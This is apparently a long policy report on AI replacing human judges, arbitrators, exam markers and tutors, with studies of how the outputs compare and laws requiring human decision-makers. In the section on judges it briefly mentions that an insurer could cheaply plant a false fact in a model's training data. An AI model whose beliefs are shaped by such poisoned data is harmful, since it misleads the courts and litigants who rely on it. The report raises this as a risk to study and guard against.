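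Volokh's test works well for the accident, because experts can see whether an opinion applies the rule correctly, but a good writer could produce a persuasive opinion for either side of the trampoline case. Passing the test would show that a model can justify a result as well as judges do, but not which result a court should want. Volokh could fairly answer that nobody requires human judges to do more than justify their results well.

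Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that even an AI that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide would do so through correlations between patterns in legal texts, which he considers the wrong basis for a judgment. This objection matters little in the Wyoming case, where the passenger mainly needs the right state's law. It matters more where a court is extending the law to something new, because the reasons behind an old pattern may no longer apply. But Spamann and Klöhn's judges seem to have decided partly on grounds they would not have defended in writing, and a fair comparison would require human judges, too, to decide on the right basis.

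Other defenders of human judges care about who decides. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson hold that a judge should be someone who could be in the defendant's place, because such a person knows what prison would mean and lives under the same criminal law. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) summarises a related argument by Nathalie Smuha, who draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to argue that good judging needs some inherently human virtues as well as legal knowledge.

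Neither argument depends on accuracy, so evidence that AI makes fewer mistakes can't refute them. How much they justify depends on the stakes. Few people would accept extra errors about which state's law governs an insurance payment just so that whoever decides can imagine being a passenger. The trampoline case is much the same, since neither the installer nor the insurer faces prison. The argument is most convincing when a court decides whether to punish someone, but even there it is partly an ideal, because a federal judge with a secure job and salary is unlikely ever to be in the position of most defendants.

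Posner defended human judges on different grounds in a lecture at Chicago in April 2026, naming three obstacles to replacing them. AI can't reliably explain its decisions, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced them. Judges also belong to an institution with higher courts, other jurisdictions and political pressures, which would be hard to reproduce. And AI learns from published opinions, which give an official explanation but often leave out how the judge actually decided. For a close call, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

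The first obstacle is a weak reason to prefer people, because experiments in his own field found that judges did not mention what had influenced them. Frazier and Cox (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss a similar point from Courtney Cox's work, that human judges also struggle to explain decisions when they are unsure what they ought to do. The remark about the coin is more persuasive, but it doesn't apply to the Wyoming accident, which doesn't involve a coin flip. Whoever decides that a trampoline is landscaping settles a small point of law for everyone with a similar policy. Americans can argue about who becomes a judge, since the president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, but they have no comparable say over a company's next model, which might produce a different reading of the policy.

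Machine judges would also attract manipulation. An insurer with thousands of landscaping policies, for example, would have a good reason to plant a false fact in a model's training data. A speaker at a panel reported in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited research by Google computer scientists suggesting that someone could do this for as little as $60.

An algorithm can therefore match a judge on the accident, but it is unclear what a match would mean for the trampoline. If no answer is correct, nobody can say that an algorithm is correct more often than a judge. Advocates of reassignment would need a reason other than accuracy there, and would have to explain why the company that supplies the model should have a judge's power to make law.

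### Arbitration by AI

AI has gone furthest in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association now has an AI arbitrator. Decoder's *The surprising case for AI judges* (2026) reports that it is starting with construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, and that a human arbitrator remains involved. These limits are sensible because nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying, and construction companies are used to negotiating how their disputes will be settled.

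Bridget McCormack, who heads the association, was previously chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court. Feiner writes in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that her work there included complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence or rule on parts of a case. According to Decoder, the AI arbitrator gives the parties repeated feedback so that they feel heard and understood. This feedback might also catch such omissions before the decision. The association could find out whether the human arbitrator improves the result by recording how often arbitrators override the AI and having others review those cases blind.

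A start-up that sells an AI arbitrator called Arbitrus is less cautious. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say that their product already performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Kieffaber also thinks textualists must accept machine judges. The three expect private arbitration of this kind to gradually outcompete public courts.

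Arbitration is a reasonable place to experiment with AI because the parties consent to it, but that consent can be weak. Two builders may knowingly choose an AI arbitrator, while a patient who accepts an app's terms of service, like Doctronic's, may not notice that they require arbitration. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal commentator David Lat suggests a more careful experiment for public courts, trying AI in minor cases after every party has agreed.

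### The judge's signature

Chief Justice John Roberts has predicted that human judges "will be around for a while". He also predicted that AI will significantly affect judicial work, particularly in trial courts, as quoted in *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026). In a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges, published in spring 2026 and described in The Prompt's *AI in the Courtroom*, more than 60% had already used at least one AI tool in their work, and about 22% used AI daily or weekly.

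Those figures cover very different uses, and Althouse (2026) points out that the survey counts only judges who admitted using AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, has AI produce a timeline of each case and a summary of each side's arguments. Althouse quotes him calling it "just an extra set of eyes" that saves his clerks up to an hour. Producing a timeline is very different from ruling on a case, but a judge who reads only the summary may never learn of an argument it left out.

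In March 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a pilot of Learned Hand, a tool named after an American judge. Perfect for Roquefort Cheese's *gort-appointed attorney* (2026) reports that it drafts opinions and tentative rulings from precedent in the individual judge's style, and that a person must vet the drafts before the court issues a ruling. Supporters see such tools as relief for overworked courts, as Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026) argues.

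This formally keeps a human in the loop, but a tentative ruling shows the parties which way the judge is leaning before they argue, so the losing side may spend its hearing trying to overturn a conclusion that a machine reached first. Like a physician with forty discharges to sign, the judge faces the temptation to approve drafts without careful review, and this may be especially easy when a draft is in the judge's own style. Slaw also raises the danger that AI-drafted judgments will gradually narrow how judges describe and develop the common law, the body of law that courts build up case by case.

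Guidance for judges mostly leaves them to check AI's output themselves. Norton and Rapoport describe guidelines in which a working group of judges and lawyers warns that AI's results may be inaccurate, that it may introduce information the parties had no chance to rebut, and that relying on it too much could undermine human judgement. Lawfare argues that courts lack a secure place of their own to compare models and study their failures before using them in live cases. Without one, each judge has to discover a model's weaknesses while deciding a case.

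In a Nevada lawsuit, *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant alleged that a state judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling in his case, and argued that this couldn't count as a judicial act. Gloria Navarro, a federal judge, dismissed the suit in August 2026. As Reason reports, judges have absolute immunity from civil liability even when they act maliciously or in error, unless they clearly lack jurisdiction or the act isn't judicial. Navarro held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so the immunity would apply even if the allegation were true, and the court didn't have to determine whether it was.

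The decision isn't an approval of rulings by AI. Eugene Volokh, who wrote the report, notes that the litigant can still raise his objection in a state appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. For a point of law, an appeal is a fairly good remedy, because appeal courts normally decide legal questions afresh, whoever or whatever wrote the original ruling. It helps much less if the litigant can't afford to appeal or the appeal judges consult the same model. The Utah patient can at least try to sue Doctronic, whereas a litigant harmed by an AI-written ruling has no one to claim damages from, as was already the case with rulings that judges wrote themselves.

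By December, judges' use of AI had become common enough that the law professor Lawrence Lessig addressed the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026), part of a series against shaming people for using AI. Shame is a poor safeguard because it encourages judges to hide what they do, whereas Newsom's openness about using AI in the trampoline case let everyone examine his method. A judge who decides a case and lets AI write up the reasons delegates much less than one who lets AI choose the winner, but the two opinions could look identical.

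In the courts described here, AI now does some of the reading, summarising and drafting, while judges keep the legal authority to decide. It is unknown how much of the deciding AI has also taken over, because a survey of who uses AI doesn't measure how often it changes a result. A court running a pilot could measure this by having judges record their own decision in a random sample of cases before they see the AI's draft. If judges then nearly always signed drafts that contradicted their recorded decisions, they would be contributing little more than their legal authority.

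## Teachers who mark work and teach pupils

No later event can show that an essay mark was right, just as none can settle a legal ruling on whether a trampoline counts as landscaping. But examiners share a mark scheme, so researchers can test whether a machine agrees with them as closely as they agree with one another. Teaching should be easier to judge because pupils can take a test afterwards, but a pupil with AI at hand may produce excellent work and learn nothing from it.

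### Measuring a match in marking

Two examiners marking the same essay out of 20 may give it 12 and 14. If examiners often differ by two marks, it is unreasonable to expect a machine to match either of them exactly. Researchers therefore compare the gap between the machine and an examiner with the gap between two examiners.

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, 2026) applied this standard to 32,534 answers from mock GCSEs, which are practice for the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each answer. Off-the-shelf language models generally agreed with the examiners about as closely as the examiners agreed with each other, and the best models agreed more closely. The models did well on English essays and messy handwritten maths, and small models did nearly as well as large ones.

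A machine can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other because examiners make random errors. Let σ² be the variance of an examiner's errors and m² the variance of the machine's. If all the errors are unrelated, the average squared gap between two examiners' marks is 2σ², and the average squared gap between an examiner's mark and the machine's is σ² + m². The second gap is smaller only if m² is less than σ², meaning the machine is more accurate than a single examiner. This reasoning fails if the machine has learned a bias that the examiners share.

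A useless marking machine can also show good average agreement. If nearly every essay in a class deserves between 57 and 63 out of 100, a machine that gave everyone 60 without reading the essays would rarely be more than three marks out. Testers therefore need to check whether the machine ranks pupils correctly and how accurately it marks the best and worst of them.

Automated markers can also rely on superficial features such as length. Eedi's *AI in Education #1* reports that Daisy Christodoulou, of the assessment company No More Marking, would rather have a model with 80% agreement that ignored an essay's length than one with 95% that relied on it, because pupils would soon learn to write more and the second model's accuracy would collapse. She cited an automated marker that gave top marks to one paragraph repeated 37 times.

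### Essays compared in pairs

No More Marking runs writing assessments for schools, mostly in England. It first asked language models to give each piece of writing a mark, but the models sometimes made large errors that nobody could explain, according to the company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* The company then switched the models to *comparative judgement*, which it already used with teachers. A judge reads two pieces and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns thousands of these choices into a score for each piece.

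In one assessment, 177 secondary schools submitted about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils aged 11 to 14. Teachers made 133,983 comparisons, and the AI agreed with 83% of them, about as often as teachers usually agree with one another. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports only 324 serious disagreements, of more than 80 points on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700. In the largest one, the company decided that the teacher had undervalued a good piece because of poor handwriting. The company, which is assessing its own product, says that human error caused all the really big disagreements so far.

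AI judges may give a narrower range of scores than teachers do. When pupils aged seven and eight took a writing assessment, almost half of the schools chose AI judges and the rest used teachers. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that both groups averaged 493, but the standard deviation was 39 in the AI-judged group and 46 in the other, so fewer pupils got very high or very low scores from the AI. The schools chose their own judges, so the pupils may have differed, but an AI that pulled scores towards the middle would produce the same pattern. The AI also agreed with teachers less often on history essays (77%) than it typically does on writing (85%), which suggests that historical content is harder for it to judge than prose.

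No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons and teachers 10%, which it says is enough for a person to see every script twice. The teachers are useful partly because they see the pupil's original script, while the AI judges a typed transcription. The company admits in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that the transcription sometimes improves on what the pupil wrote, so a young child's muddled sentence may reach the AI as a clear one.

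No More Marking explains that its AI ranks and marks every mock GCSE script. A teacher marks a selected sample with the official mark scheme, and the company uses the teacher's marks to adjust the AI's up or down. The teacher sets the standard but never has to decide whether to override a particular mark, which avoids much of the problem of reviewers overturning correct outputs.

### Style and substance at university

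AI did much worse with university essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a study, published in May 2026, of 761 psychology essays by 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with a range of instructions and kept the best version for each. The models chose the same degree class as the human markers for 63% of essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan.

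The models probably did best at Cambridge because the marks there varied least, so a middling guess was more often right. On average, all three models gave several points less than human markers to essays the humans had marked at 75, a solid first, and several points more to essays the humans had marked at 50. They also gave higher marks to essays with greater length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences, which often have little to do with the quality of an argument.

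The percentages alone don't show that the models mark worse than a second lecturer would, because two lecturers often choose different classes too. Some of the drift towards the middle would also appear with any second marker. The essays that got 75 probably include a few that a generous lecturer marked too high, so a fair second marker would give the group a lower mark on average. The models' bias towards long essays and elaborate prose is harder to excuse, because students could exploit it.

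The models agreed with one another much more than with people, according to OpRaise, the project behind the study. A university therefore couldn't rely on a second AI to catch the first one's mistakes. Other researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that the AI's marks were higher on average than human markers' and were an unreliable guide to students' performance.

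The school and university results may differ as much because of the marking method as because of the essays. The university researchers asked for a mark out of 100, an approach No More Marking had abandoned. Nobody in these studies compared the psychology essays in pairs. The models have also improved since April, though a better model might still reward style if its instructions allowed it to.

### Assistants who see the AI's suggestions

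At the University of Michigan, 11 teaching assistants used GPT-4o to help them comment on economics essays. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*. Their tool, FeedbackWriter, checked each essay against a detailed list of criteria and drafted comments that the assistants could use, edit or ignore. The researchers randomly split the assistants' classes, 354 students in all, into a group that received comments written with the AI and a group that received comments written without it, then swapped the groups for the second essay.

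Students who got the AI-assisted comments improved their drafts from an average of 47% to 69%, while the others went from 50% to 67%. After adjusting for differences between students, the researchers estimated the effect at half a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But the two groups did about equally well on a test of the same economics after revising, so the AI-assisted comments had not measurably improved students' understanding of the subject.

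Even the higher essay scores should be treated with some caution, because GPT-4o also did the scoring. In a check of 60 essays, its scores matched an expert's on 84.6% of the criteria. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert only about one percentage point more often, so a newer model would not have changed much.

The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements on whether an essay met a criterion, but automation bias may have raised that rate because they had seen the AI's answer first. The expert's marks imply that the AI was wrong about 15.4% of the time. If so, at least 4% of its judgements would have stayed wrong even if every change was right, because the assistants changed only 11.3%. The assistants saved no time, though they wrote much longer comments and their scores became more consistent.

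Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* claims more than the trial supports. No group of students got comments from the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the assistants were needed. An older experiment in Brazil, with about 19,000 pupils in 178 schools, did include a group that got feedback only from software. Their essays improved, and adding human graders did not improve essays further, although pupils thought the feedback was better when people were involved.

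### When the machine marks first

Texas went further than either university in December 2023, when it began using software to score written answers in its state tests, which children take from about age eight. The Texas Education Agency had trained the software on about 3,000 answers that people had scored twice. The software gives each answer a score and a confidence level, and people rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those with low confidence levels. The agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year and to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers instead of about 6,000.

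This is another case of selective referral, so a person may never see a mistake that the software makes with high confidence. A family can pay $50 to have a person rescore a test, and the state refunds the fee if the score goes up. That's a reasonable safeguard for parents who understand the system and can spare the money. After the first round, some school districts noticed an unusual number of zeros and couldn't tell whether the software or the new questions had caused them. The state could have settled this by having people score a random sample of the zeros without seeing the software's score.

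England doesn't let AI alone mark work for its national qualifications. Ofqual (2024), the exams regulator, published its approach to AI in April 2024 and revised it in July 2026. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as a person, so AI can't be the only marker, even of work that a school or college marks itself. But the government's 2025 guidance lets teachers use AI to mark everyday work such as homework and quizzes, provided they check the results. European Union law treats AI that assesses students as high-risk.

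Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students in important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had marked first. At present, a student who appeals can get a second human review, and many more might want one if the first marker were a machine. But an exam board could run a pilot to find out how many students would appeal, and so what the reviews would cost.

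### The A-level grades of 2020

Ofqual has particular reason to be careful, because in 2020 it gave hundreds of thousands of students grades that no examiner had decided. That March, the government cancelled the summer's A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. For each subject, Ofqual asked schools for the grade each student would probably have got and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest.

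Teachers were generous. Their grades would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries, compared with about 25% the year before. To keep standards steady, Ofqual used a statistical model that worked as follows:

1. The model took the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted this pattern if the 2020 students had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams.
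3. It handed out the resulting grades in order of the teachers' ranking, with the highest grade going to the student at the top.
4. If a school had only about five students or fewer in a subject, the teachers' grades stood. With up to about 15 students, the model mixed the two, and above that it ignored the teachers' grades and used only their ranking.

Suppose a school had 20 history students and nobody there had got an A* in three years. Unless the 2020 class had better results at 16 than earlier classes, the best student could not get an A* from the model, however good she was. If one student in 20 had usually failed, the lowest-ranked student would fail too, even if the teachers thought he deserved a D.

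The fourth step made things worse because small classes are more common in private schools, which therefore kept more of their teachers' generous grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools but by only 2 points at comprehensives, which are state schools that don't select pupils by ability.

On 13 August students learned that the model had lowered 39.1% of their teachers' grades and raised 2.2%. It had lowered about one in 28 of all the teachers' grades by two grades or more. Many students lost university places. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, but it withdrew them the same evening. Students protested in Westminster against "the algorithm", and on 17 August the government gave every student the teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

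Nationally, the model's grades were probably closer to normal exam results than the teachers' were. Ofqual designed the model to keep national results steady, and it did. But nobody can say how many students it graded wrongly, because they never sat the exams. The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to know which jailed defendants would have come back to court.

The history student's complaint would stand even if the average were accurate, because her grade depended on how earlier students at her school had done, and nothing she had written could change it. An exam can also be unfair to her, if she is ill on the day or gets a harsh examiner, but it gives her a chance to show what she can do. Her complaint is a strong objection to basing someone's grade on other people's results, but it hardly applies to software that judges her own essay. The teachers' grades, which millions of people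 came to see as the humane alternative, were also unfair, since students with optimistic teachers got higher grades than equally good students with strict ones.

### Learning with AI and learning afterwards

A good mark tells a pupil how well they have done, but teaching has to change what they can do later. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues published a Stanford University review of 52 studies of generative AI in education that could separate the effects of AI from other causes. Of these, 42 tested tools for students and 12 tested tools for teachers and tutors, with two counted in both groups. The results vary a great deal:

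| Students | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 at high school in Turkey | Maths practice with unrestricted GPT-4, or without AI | Better practice grades, but scores 17% lower in an exam without AI |
| 85 undergraduates in Brazil | Preparing a presentation with ChatGPT, or with traditional resources | 3.2 hours of work instead of 5.8, but lower scores in a surprise test 45 days later |
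| 211 undergraduates in the United States | Learning a new topic with AI, or with traditional resources | Better knowledge at once and a week later |
| 6,997 aged about 11 to 14 in the United States | A maths practice website with an AI tutor, or without one | Fewer questions completed and no overall gain in a later test |
| 1,423 aged about 12 to 14 in Sierra Leone | Lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini half the time, or ordinary lessons | Maths scores 0.26 standard deviations higher after eight weeks |

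The Turkish experiment shows why testing students while they can still use the AI is misleading. Anyone who looked only at the practice grades would have thought GPT-4 was teaching well. A version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a similar conclusion from the OECD, that gains made with AI often vanish when students lose access to it.

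Walker and colleagues think AI helps more when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce the work. Most of the evidence fits this view, but designers can't simply follow it as a rule. In one experiment with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation straight away did better afterwards than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. Hints may be useful when they contain good teaching and merely annoying otherwise.

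Students' opinions are also a poor guide to how much they learn. Among 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered it better than those who only used a chatbot, but the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. None of the 52 studies shows whether gains from AI last for years, and many used models that are now old.

### An AI tutor against a teacher

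Few of these studies compared AI with a human teacher. Researchers at Cambridge University Press & Assessment did so in a study published in December 2026. They randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at an English college to an AI tutor from Khan Academy, one-to-one help from a teacher, or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The students worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute sessions. Both the AI and the teachers gave hints but not answers, according to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026).

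The analysis covered 149 students' answers. The AI may have helped them keep trying, but the teachers were better at helping them master hard problems and at reducing stress. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes the AI's teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than the teachers'.

This is good evidence that one AI tutor doesn't yet match a teacher who has only one student to help, but most students never get that kind of attention. The British government plans to give AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils, and Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the evidence for them is "lacking". For a pupil whose parents can't pay for a tutor, the choice may be between the AI and no tutor. A 40-minute experiment is not much help in judging that choice,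 because it can't show whether the pupil would still be using the AI months later.

Adults can also supervise an AI tutor. In five British schools, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 used a maths chat service in which either a person wrote the messages or Google's LearnLM drafted them and an expert tutor checked each one. The pupils with LearnLM did at least as well as the others, and better on new topics. The tutors' checks kept the teaching safe, but the trial had no unsupervised group, so it does not show how much the checks contributed.

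### Getting pupils to use the software

Most pupils don't use educational software as much as its makers recommend, which is a more basic problem than bad hints. Researchers call this the "five-percent problem" because, as a rule of thumb, only about one pupil in 20 does. A program that works well for those pupils may do nothing for the rest of the class.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. In the first, 6,000 pupils aged about 11 to 14 in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to a maths program called Goblins during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped by text, on a whiteboard or by speaking as a cartoon version of the pupil's own teacher. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's maths test than similar pupils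 who used Goblins less or not at all. The pupils who used it more might have been keener on maths, so the study can't show that Goblins caused the difference.

Half the pupils reached two problems a week, including many who are usually hard to engage. Liu thinks talking to a familiar face helped, and the teachers who assigned the problems probably helped too. But only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common target, and that is almost the same share as in the old five-percent problem.

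In the second study, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 Maryland professors to add an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The university was considering giving it to all 40,000 students. Students with the assistant engaged less with their courses and got lower grades, which suggests that students can treat access to help as a reason to do less. The design is stronger than that of the Goblins study, but with only 30 professors, a few unusual classes could have affected the result.

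Adults seem to make a difference when AI is used in teaching. In a trial with 874 American teachers, some received AI summaries of which pupils were struggling with their assignments. Those teachers' pupils started and completed more of the work, though their scores didn't improve. In another trial, 900 human tutors taught 1,800 pupils, who talked to a person throughout. Tutors who got live suggestions from an AI raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by 4 to 14 percentage points, with the largest gains among weaker tutors. Lu and colleagues also cite two studies in which people and AI together taught middle-school maths better than AI alone.

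That differs from diagnosis, where adding a person to a more accurate machine often made the results worse. The accuracy of a diagnosis doesn't depend on whether the patient is paying attention, but an explanation of fractions is useless to a child who has stopped listening. So far, adults are better than machines at noticing that and doing something about it.

### Schools that give the lessons to software

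Alpha School, a group of private schools that began in Austin, Texas, has reorganised the school day on this basis. Its pupils spend about two hours each morning learning academic subjects from software that adapts to their progress, and the rest of the day on projects and practical skills. Adults called "guides" set goals with the pupils, encourage them and deal with problems, but don't give the lessons. In this report's terms, the school has reassigned instruction but kept people for the work that software does badly.

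Alpha claims, based on its own figures, that its pupils learn about twice as fast as others and score near the top of the country in a widely used set of tests. Most of its campuses charge $40,000 a year or more, and children whose parents can afford that and choose an experimental school would probably do well in most places. None of the 52 studies in the Stanford review tests a school of this kind. In January 2025, Pennsylvania rejected a related organisation's application to open a publicly funded online school and called the model "untested", though Arizona had approved a similar one.

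A publicly funded version could provide much better evidence. If it had more applicants than places, it would have to choose by lottery, and researchers could compare the children who got in with those who didn't. They would also need to look at more than test scores. If the pupils worked hard because of the guides, a cheaper school that copied the software but hired fewer adults might fail.

### Whether a pupil is owed a teacher's judgement

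Students at the three British universities called marking by academics part of a "social contract", and many said they would feel cheated if AI did it. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) also reports that students tend to be "vehemently opposed". This is understandable, because someone who spends three weeks on an essay has written it partly for somebody to read.

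Students wouldn't necessarily get worse feedback from AI. The university researchers found that staff and students struggled to tell the AI's comments from a lecturer's when both were about the same length. In Germany, 391 pupils revised their essays about equally well whether GPT-4 or a teacher had commented on them, and those who received immediate comments from GPT-4 found them more useful. The objection is mainly that students would lose a human reader, and more accurate marking can't change that.

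There is some evidence that pupils are affected when a teacher hands work to AI, even if nobody tells them. In a trial of 193 teachers in Turkey, researchers gave some of them a GPT-4o assistant for a term. These teachers mostly used it to produce teaching materials, which they hardly changed. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident, and those with weaker teachers did worse in exams. The trial concerned preparation more than marking, but it gives reason to doubt that a teacher's effort makes no difference as long as the worksheet looks the same.

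Teachers also learn from marking. A teacher commenting on a No More Marking post said that when AI judged nearly everything, the staff saw very few pieces of writing and found it hard to know how the year group was getting on. Even a perfectly accurate AI would have caused this problem, because the staff would still have seen very little of the writing. Her school now plans to limit AI to half of the judgements for its youngest writers.

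But the gains from automation are large for some pupils. In No More Marking's national history assessment, each teacher judged for less than 20 minutes on average. A teacher with 150 essays to mark may take weeks to return them, by which time the class has moved on, and may mark the last 50 less carefully than the first. A pupil at a school without a history specialist may get no useful comments at all, so insisting on a teacher's own judgement would not help that pupil.

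The strength of the claim depends on what the mark is for. A GCSE examiner never meets the pupil, so no relationship is lost if a machine marks the script. The pupil needs an accurate mark, an explanation and a way to appeal. A well-tested machine might provide the first two, with people handling the appeals. A teacher who reads a weekly essay can notice that a child has misunderstood the Reformation, or has suddenly stopped trying, and can speak to her the next morning. Yet England's rules require a person to mark the GCSE and let AI do most of the marking of homework. That makes sense for limiting the harm from a wrong mark, but a school that cared most about the relationship between teacher and pupil would do nearly the reverse.

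## Laws that require a human decision-maker

England's rule that a person must mark a GCSE covers a single task. Broader laws apply to almost any important decision that software makes about someone, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. Some require a human to take part before the decision takes effect, while others only let the affected person ask for a human to get involved afterwards.

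Suppose a tenant loses her job and applies for help with her rent. An algorithm at the benefits office rejects her application because it counts a one-off redundancy payment as a monthly salary. A caseworker who looked at her bank statements would probably notice the mistake, but the law may not require anyone to check them.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a benefit does. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists similar rules in countries including Kenya and Brazil.

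The right has three exceptions. An organisation can automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. So the benefits office needs either a caseworker who takes part in the decision or a law that allows automated refusals.

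The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an office could pay someone just to click "approve". European regulators have tried to close it with guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture".

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed another loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score, and SCHUFA would not fully explain the calculation. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had refused the loan. But the lender couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't know the formula. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

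By the same reasoning, if a contractor scored the tenant's application and the office nearly always refused people with her score, the score would probably count as the decision, even with a caseworker's name on the letter.

It can be hard to tell how strongly someone draws on a score. In the Dane County bail trial, judges followed most of the recommendations they saw, but judges who couldn't see them made the recommended decision nearly as often. A regulator would therefore learn more by comparing decisions made with and without the score than by counting how often staff agree with it.

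Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed altering it as part of a wider revision of digital law, but governments seem to have resisted. In March 2026, the campaign group EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the change, in its *Assessment of the first draft*. The governments agreed their position on the whole package in October, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that three-way negotiations between the EU's institutions come next.

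### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies build risky systems and how organisations use them. *Article 14*, in the current text published by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system's maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

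The article requires people to approve each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two people must confirm each match, although other laws can waive this for police and border control. For most other systems, including the one that refused the tenant, a human on the loop could be enough.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, so the tenant would at least know that software was involved.

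These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

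A system already in use on the start date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office bought its algorithm this year and doesn't significantly change the design, Article 14 might not help the tenant until then.

### The British relaxation

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a more permissive rule. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify what that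 means.

An office that used only income data could therefore let the algorithm refuse the tenant without a caseworker. If she applied for a disability benefit and the algorithm used her medical records, the office would need her explicit consent or a legal basis that included a substantial public interest.

| | Must a person take part before the refusal? | What else the tenant can expect |
|---|---|---|
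| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | If a law authorises the automated refusal, the protections that law provides |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, but trained staff must be able to override or stop the system | Notice that the office uses a high-risk system |
| UK Act of 2025 | No, unless the algorithm uses sensitive data and no exception applies | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the refusal |

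The British change probably matters more to private companies than to benefits agencies. Under the old rule, legislation could already authorise automated benefit decisions, but an employer using automation to sort job applications generally needed the applicants' consent or had to show that automation was necessary for a contract.

### Green's case against human oversight

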